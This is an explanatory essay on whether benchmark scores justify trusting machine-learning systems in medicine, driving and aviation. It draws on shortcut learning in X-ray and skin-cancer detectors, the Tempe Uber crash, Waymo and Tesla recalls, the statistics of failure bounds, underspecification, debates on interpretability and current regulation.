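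Few of these detectors became useful. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. It presents software that checks large collections of X-rays for such problems before anyone trains a model on them.

Researchers can also test a collection for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trained networks that could use only one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive from negative cases, that property is a shortcut in the collection. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three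 had supplied the positive examples for the Spanish data in the earlier study. The shortcuts in the Spanish data may have come from combining these positives with another hospital's negatives, or they may have been of a kind that these tests do not cover.

### Ink on the skin

Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before they remove it. If ink appears more often in photographs of melanomas than in photographs of harmless moles, a network can learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Winkler and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a network that separated melanomas from harmless moles. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the network wrongly rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there was ink beside them. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly called harmless, fell significantly.

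In a clinic, this mistake would mainly cause needless worry and surgery. It would also make the network least useful for the moles that doctors had already singled out, because doctors mark those with ink.

The researchers who describe this result kept photographs with surgical markings in their own study. They thought the ink mattered less there because every picture showed a melanoma, and the task was to tell invasive melanomas from those confined to the top layer of skin. They acknowledge that doctors might still outline thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often. A model can use the ink as a shortcut only if it appears more often with one label, so people have to check for this in each task.

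### When medical networks do well

Networks have also outperformed doctors, though often in tests that cannot rule out shortcuts. In *Deep learning model for the automatic classification of COVID-19 pneumonia* (2022), a network sorted 150 X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy with 86.7% accuracy, while six radiologists scored between 56.7% and 77.3%. But the X-rays came from six hospitals that had also supplied some of the training data, so the network may have had cues the radiologists did not know about.

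The evidence for skin cancer is broader. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) includes a comparison on 1,511 pictures in which a network was right 80.3% of the time and 302 people, mostly dermatologists, were right 63.6% of the time. When people could see the network's probabilities, their accuracy rose to 77%, but they did not get better at judging whether a spot was malignant. Sorting pictures also differs from examining a patient, whose skin a doctor can touch.

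A network can perform worse at a new hospital for reasons other than having learned a shortcut. In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* (2023), networks had to tell healthy children from those with bacterial or viral pneumonia. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was up to 0.19 lower on a second hospital's data than on one Chinese hospital's public data. For viral pneumonia, one network's score fell by 0.32. But the second hospital had confirmed its diagnoses with laboratory and clinical evidence, so some of the fall may reflect more careful labels or cases that are hard to separate on any X-ray.

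A prospective trial, which follows new patients, avoids some of these problems because it measures what happens to people. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI helped decide how many radiologists should read it. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial did not test whether the AI used the same features as a radiologist. But for the women in the study, finding more cancers matters more than how the AI recognised them, as long as the AI keeps working when the equipment or the patients change.

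### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

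Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted where the object would go from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its category, such as continuing along its lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay still. Whenever a label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions and started again.

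| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
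| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving sideways, towards the car's lane, but the software stopped using them in its prediction each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use a few positions, it still predicted that she would pass safely beside the car, because it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes.

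Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough for the software to predict that she would cross the road. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough.

The delay mattered because the car had room to stop. At 2.5 seconds before the impact, it was still nearly 160 feet away, and it needed about 140 feet to stop from that speed within the software's normal braking limits. With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. With 1.2 seconds left, it predicted that she would be in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible.

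### What else went wrong in Tempe

Uber feared false alarms, so it designed the software to wait one second before braking hard. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits after that second, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It did this 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB did not name the changing labels as the probable cause. It named the employee's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone, on which a television show was streaming. An attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also listed several contributing factors:

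- Uber had not properly assessed the risks of its software, supervised the people in its cars, or dealt with their tendency to stop paying attention when the car drove itself.
- The woman crossed away from a crosswalk, and drugs may have impaired her judgement.
- Arizona did too little to oversee the testing of automated cars.

Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars and switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Based on Volvo's simulations, this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

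Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard without waiting. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Since the new version was better at both recognising her and predicting her path, the simulation does not show whether either improvement alone would have been enough.

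### Robotaxis and school buses

In 2019, according to the NTSB, no production car on public roads drove without a person ready to take over. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now runs thousands of robotaxis with nobody behind the wheel. Their failures are well documented because the company has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator.

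In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some of them had driven past stopped school buses, though nobody was hit. US drivers must wait while a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that the cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, so they had evidently responded to it. But the software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update changed how the software predicted what others would do, it sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it on.

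Waymo finished updating the cars in mid-November 2025, but Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes another case in Austin on 12 January. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update in November 2026 and found that most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. If so, the conflict between the two rules may not have been the only cause.

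A recall over flooded roads has a simpler explanation, which is that a Waymo car recognised the danger but did not respond as most people would. In April 2026, the empty car detected water that it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Closed lanes and blinding light

Failures of recognition were at least partly to blame when Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them. In May, seven drove between the cones that closed a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the incidents to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.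 It updated the software in June to address both problems.

The cars had further problems by November. California barred them from its freeways after three drove into construction zones and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then filed another recall over cars entering closed lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 such entries and reports that the cars will stay off freeways until Waymo has a final fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this problem.

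The clearest current case about perception is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires a driver to supervise it and relies only on cameras. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog or dust, one of them fatal. The system often failed to detect that its cameras' visibility was poor, or warned the driver only just before the crash. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's records, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence, including documents related to one titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

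People also see badly in glare, but they usually know it and slow down. Drivers who supervise a system may not notice when its vision has degraded, and they may stop watching the road, as the employee in Tempe did. In March 2026, the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system.

### Do robotaxis crash more than people?

Recalls and investigations do not measure a system's overall danger because they do not compare its crashes with the distance it has driven. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas and reported far fewer crashes with injuries per mile. Waymo supplied the data, and the comparison covered ordinary streets, so it is weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones. But it shows that a system can make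 mistakes few people would make and still injure fewer people.

A crash that injures someone is not always evidence of poor recognition, because a car can recognise every child it sees and still drive too fast past places where one might run out. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in clear daylight, causing minor injuries. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school.

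### Which failures came from a mismatch with human concepts?

The medical shortcuts are the clearest mismatches. A radiologist would not treat an X-ray's origin at Mount Sinai, or an unusual style of side marker, as a sign of lung disease. These features were not part of the human concept, and they became useless or misleading when the images changed. Better data can remove such shortcuts only if someone has thought to look for them.

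In Tempe, the most important mismatch with human concepts was in how Uber's software used its categories. Mistaking a person with a bicycle for a bicycle at night is an ordinary error, and there is no evidence that a shortcut caused it. A person unsure which of the two they were seeing would still have seen one thing moving steadily into the road. When the software changed an object's label, it treated the object as new, with no history of movement. Engineers had written that rule, so a more accurate classifier would have made the problem rarer without removing it.

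The Tesla crashes seem to have happened mainly because the system lacked information. Even a humanlike concept of a car doesn't help a system that cannot see the car in front of it, though a person would be more likely to know that something was wrong. The flooded road incident was a failure of system design, since the car detected the water. The school bus problem, as Waymo first explained it, was also a design failure, but given the later incidents, it could also have other causes.

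The freeway cases are the hardest to classify because Waymo's explanation allows for two faults that need different repairs. The car may not recognise a row of cones as a closed lane, in which case it lacks a concept that nearly every driver has. Or it may recognise the cones but wrongly give priority to avoiding another hazard, and so drive between them.

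## Does a high benchmark score justify trust in safety-critical use?

The pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931, largely because it could tell the hospitals apart. Anyone who bought it on the strength of that score would have been relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The test items resemble those the system will meet in use.
2. The score measures the ability it is named after, such as detecting pneumonia.
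3. Past success predicts future success.
4. The remaining errors are rare and mild enough for the intended use.

If all four hold, people can reasonably trust the system for that use. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) analyse benchmarks similarly in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They treat a score as a measurement, like the result of an intelligence test, and list the extra assumptions that each wider conclusion needs. They compare the steps from score to conclusion to the spans of a bridge, because one weak step can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound.

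### What a perfect record can show

Even a perfect score on a fair test proves less than one might expect. Suppose the test items are independent random draws from the cases a system will meet, and the system gets all *n* of them right. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

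(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small, and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. After 10,000 trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails less than about once in 3,300 cases. One failure in those 10,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 2,100.

A failure rate of 1 in 3,300 may be fine for sorting holiday photographs, but a system that reads a million scans a year would fail about 300 times. Showing that a driving system is safe takes far more evidence, because deaths are rare per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covered 56.7 million miles, which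 was enough to compare injuries but not deaths.

In aviation, tests alone can't show that a system is safe enough. Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of non-stop flying. Instead, they base their case for safety on the design. They work out how each part can fail and add backups that are unlikely to fail at the same time. This is harder with a neural network, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows.

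The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten thousand video frames from 100 drives are closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. With 100 trials, the bound is 3%. Reusing a test too often can also make the result unreliable. If engineers adjust a network every time it fails and rerun the same test, a result with no failures partly reflects those adjustments.

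### Conditions missing from the test

More trials make the bound tighter only for the conditions that the test samples. Let *q* be the share of cases in use that belong to a kind missing from the test. The test says nothing about the failure rate for those cases, which could be anything up to 100%. After *n* clean trials, the best bound on the overall failure rate is therefore

(1 − *q*) · 3/*n* + *q*.

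If a pedestrian detector passes 10,000 trials in clear weather and 2% of its use will be in fog, where it is untested, the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.03% at 95% confidence. Passing a million clear-weather trials would lower the bound only to 2.0003%. It can't fall below 2% without trials in fog, because the detector might fail every time there. Passing a few hundred trials in fog could bring it below 2%.

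Random sampling from real use gives some protection, because a condition missing from a large random sample is probably rare. If one street scene in 50,000 contains an overturned lorry, a random sample of 10,000 scenes has an 82% chance of containing none. The 3/*n* bound still holds, since such a rare scene hardly affects the average. But the bound stops holding if the scene becomes more common, as snow does when a company starts to operate further north. The bound also covers only the average error rate, so a system can meet it and still fail in a rare scene where failure kills people.

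Test items can differ from the items a network classifies in use, even when researchers try hard to match them. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2019 experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Networks scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the pictures were collected, rather than to years of tuning networks to the old test set, because the newest networks had the smallest drops.

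However, the ranking of the networks barely changed, and other studies have also found that networks with higher ImageNet scores tend to do better on other sets of pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a much better guide to which network is best than to how often any network will be right. That is enough for researchers checking whether their methods are improving, but a hospital also needs to know how often a network will be right, because the best of ten systems may still be too unreliable to use. Rankings by accuracy can also miss an ability that matters, as with the two networks that had nearly equal ImageNet scores but very different scores for configural shape.

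### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two networks can behave differently in new conditions even if engineers trained them the same way on the same images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it produces depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights.

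Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so a model with either pair of values will fit data from the first weeks perfectly. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. More data from the first weeks would not show which pair is right, so someone has to find out separately how long patients stay infectious.

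To see whether the same thing happens with networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million other pictures. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

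| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict how well it would do on the corrupted ones.

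Most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies, though. Average accuracy was 56 points lower on pixelated pictures than on ordinary ones, while the copies typically differed from their average by 2 or 3 points. Picking the most accurate of the 50 would therefore have helped only a little. Underspecification makes a network's behaviour in new conditions hard to predict, but it was not the main reason for the low scores in this experiment.

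The medical results are smaller but closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random start of the last stage of training. The copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies also gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but not for the new one. The new type supplied only 287 photographs, so the size of its effect is uncertain. In a similar experiment with skin conditions, accuracy for one skin type varied between copies more than chance would easily explain, though the researchers call this result exploratory.

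Underspecification needs a different remedy from the shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors. Those shortcuts predicted the diagnosis so well that any network trained for accuracy on the same X-rays would probably have used them, so the researchers needed different X-rays. When a procedure is underspecified, some of the models it can produce may already be good enough, and engineers need further tests to find them. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress tests. Engineers can score each group of patients separately, test on data that differ in a known way, such as pictures from a new camera, or change a detail that should not affect the answer and check whether it does. All three require someone to think of the right group, camera or detail to test.

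### What the score measures

A score can be accurate and repeatable on new data but still not measure what it is supposed to measure, in which case psychologists would say the test lacks construct validity. The ImageNet challenge is supposed to measure image classification, but each picture has one official label, and by one estimate about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. The challenge dealt with this by allowing networks five guesses per picture. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a network then gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer if it guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". A network that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, although all five guesses would be sensible for a dog sitting in a street.

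In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues object to treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress towards flexible AI. Each benchmark's items were chosen for a limited purpose, and a high score shows success on those items. The problem persists with language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can mislead researchers and policymakers. It also offers a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

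Narrow benchmarks can still be useful. A test of whether a system finds tumours of a certain size on mammograms from a certain scanner may measure exactly that. But a company or journalist who shortens the result to "detects cancer" overstates it.

Scores also usually count every error equally, which matters for the fourth premise. In an invented example, two versions of a detector are tested on the same 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom use wheelchairs. The first misses 100 pedestrians at random, including one wheelchair user. The second misses all 100 wheelchair users and nobody else. Both score 99%, but no one should put the second version in a car. For this reason, Freiesleben and Zezulka add the conditions that any decision based on a score should reflect the real costs and benefits, be fair to different groups, and avoid harmful side effects on the wider system.

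### When use changes the pattern

The third premise can fail because the world changes, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner, or because people start to act on the system's answers. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals thought these patients were in such danger that they sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them.

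The rule would have passed any test on held-back records from those hospitals, because the doctors there treated all asthma patients the same way. But if hospitals had used it to decide whom to send home, those patients would have lost the treatment that made the rule true. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same asthma rule and might have learned other dangerous ones that nobody could read.

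### Is a good record enough?

Some philosophers think people can trust a system because it has proved reliable, even if nobody knows how it works. Alex John London defends this view for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He recalls that computer scientists once expected medical programs to justify their advice by appealing to causes and principles that doctors accept. London replies that medicine often does without such justifications. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They had good evidence that these drugs worked, which was a better reason to use them than a plausible theory would have been.

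Acting on a plausible theory can also kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular beats were a warning sign of sudden death, and the drugs suppressed them, so the treatment made sense. A large randomised trial later found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate compared with a placebo.

In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek give a more general account called computational reliabilism. It builds on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics. Durán and Formanek apply this theory to computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They name four sources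 of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks that the program is correct and matches measurements, tests of whether its results survive changes in the assumptions, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. A benchmark score supplies only some of this evidence, so even a reliabilist has no reason to accept a score alone as grounds for trust.

Scientists also usually write a simulation's equations from a theory of the thing it represents, so experts can judge whether the equations are sensible. Experts can't make this check on a trained network such as a pneumonia detector, because nobody writes equations for it from such a theory.

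The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about limits our understanding much more than the model's complexity does. We can understand a network that identifies melanomas from photographs fairly well, because doctors already know that a melanoma's appearance is related to the disease. We understand much less about a network that predicts people's sexual orientation from their faces, because there is little independent evidence that the face itself carries this information. The network's success may come from hairstyles or from how people photograph themselves.

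The missing link matters for reliability as well as for understanding, which is Sullivan's concern. It therefore matters even if, as a reliabilist can reply, patients want to recover rather than to understand. If we don't know why a feature goes with a label, we have little reason to expect the two to stay together in another hospital. The comparison with aspirin is weaker than it looks here, because aspirin tablets are chemically the same everywhere and human bodies differ much less between two cities than X-ray machines and their settings can. London could answer that engineers should retest the network in each new hospital. That would deal with the differences between hospitals, but it is a substantial concession, because the original score would then support trust only where it was measured.

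The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if they can build a model that is readable from the start. Her first main argument is that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong some of the time, because if it matched perfectly, people could use the explanation as the model instead. Her second is that readable models are often just as accurate. She cites a short list of rules about age and earlier offences that predicts which defendants will be arrested again about as well as a complicated commercial product does.

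The asthma case supports Rudin, since the researchers found the dangerous rule by reading the model. Her second argument works best for data in meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a readable image classifier first has to find meaningful parts in the picture, and a neural network usually does that step. Concept bottleneck models are meant to solve this problem, but information can leak through their named concepts.

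Her other argument is also open to question. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* agrees that explanations added afterwards are approximations, but holds that they can still help doctors understand what a system does, make fewer mistakes with it and justify their decisions. The risk is that a doctor will find an explanation convincing when the system's answer is wrong.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, think that choosing accuracy over readability can lead to deaths. Critics of Rudin's view sometimes raise the same concern about giving up accuracy for readability. A network only helps patients if doctors use it and interpret its answers well, and they may do this better with a slightly less accurate system that they can follow. Which effect is larger probably varies by task, and trials can measure it by counting healthy patients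 instead of correct labels.

A randomised trial would also have exposed the asthma rule, though some patients would have died, so reliabilists can answer that case well if they require trials of the decision as well as the prediction. That answer does not extend to conditions that neither trials nor tests have covered. In the formula above, *q* stays in the bound whatever *n* is. Knowing what a network uses, and why it works, is one of the few ways to reduce that uncertainty without waiting for the condition to occur. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow can predict that it will fail on grass without testing it there. Such explanations can be wrong, as they were with the heart drugs, so they are a reason to run further tests and cannot replace them.

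### Do people need a network to share their concepts?

A system can deserve trust even if its categories don't match human concepts. People sensibly trust smoke alarms with their lives, though a smoke alarm has nothing like the concept of fire. That trust is sensible because engineers know what sets the alarms off, including harmless triggers such as burnt toast, and because the alarms have a long record in the kind of building where people use them. The Swedish breast-screening trial gave good evidence for trusting its AI system without showing that the system relies on the features that radiologists look for.

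Matching human concepts is also not enough to make a network safe. People have those concepts and still misread X-rays and crash cars. Even a network that had learned the human concept of a pedestrian perfectly could have been part of the Tempe car's software, which discarded an object's history whenever its label changed.

A match can still be useful, mainly because people can more easily anticipate a system's failures when it does badly in the same conditions they do. But engineers can also predict failures without a match. If they have established that a system fails in heavy rain, they can switch it off then, whether or not people have similar difficulty. This works when the weak conditions are easy to state and recognise, but not for adversarial patterns that people barely see.

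Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it seems, and it can become weaker as a system improves. A car that made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles would be far worse than a careful driver. Yet a typical American supervising it would have to step in only about once a year, and few people can stay attentive for that long when they almost never need to act. A radiologist with time to look at each image is better placed to catch mistakes, especially if she writes down her own opinion before seeing the network's output.

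The people affected by a decision may also want reasons. A patient who is told that her mole has an irregular border and has changed colour can check this in a mirror or ask another doctor. If she is told only that the system is right for 97 of 100 patients like her, she has a reason to accept the answer, but nothing to dispute if she is one of the other three. Reasons in terms of human concepts make decisions easier to challenge, but they are only worth having if the network really used those concepts, which is difficult to establish with present methods.

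### What regulators ask for

Rules for safety-critical use require much more than test accuracy, but many are not yet in force or final. They mostly concern how a company collects its data, limits where the system may be used, plans for failures and monitors the system once it is in use. None of them separately requires the system's categories to match human concepts.

The European Union's AI Act requires risk management, control over data, and human oversight for high-risk systems, which must also be robust as well as accurate. EU lawmakers delayed these requirements in 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), they did not change the content of the requirements for the uses that the Act lists separately. The requirements apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2028, according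 to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the corresponding duty, but by October 2026 only one such standard for AI had appeared, and it covered how companies manage quality. For now, companies have to work out for themselves how much robustness is enough. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the changes have only provided more time.

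The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The guidance covers a device's whole life, from design to use in hospitals, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *AI as health care* that developers should expect to test performance across representative groups of patients, deal with bias early, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance after release. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

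Other FDA guidance, final since August 2025, lets a company describe future changes to its software in advance and then make them without a new application each time, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Underspecification makes these plans risky if they rely on an overall score, because a retrained network can match the old one on the standard test and still behave differently with a new camera. A good plan would repeat the stress tests after every change. For devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess their risks and how to test them before and after release.

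Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover road vehicles. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as when a car fails to recognise a row of cones as a closed lane. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which presumably includes a driver looking at a phone instead of the road. A revision was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

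The other document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), applies to systems that use machine learning. It describes properties that engineers can use to build a convincing argument that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. An earlier ISO summary lists the kinds of evidence involved, including data quality and completeness, and design measures that limit the effects of failures. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, works through an example with a learned object detector. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

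European aviation rules are at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal on AI in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its replies in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

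In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the evidence it wants from applicants. They should state the system's purpose, its limits and what it should not do. They should test it in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and explain how they will detect a drop in performance or a change in the data once it is in service. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it does need one if people rely on the output without such a check. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. Applicants should show that the person's role is realistic, with suitable training, alerts and a way to override the system, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.
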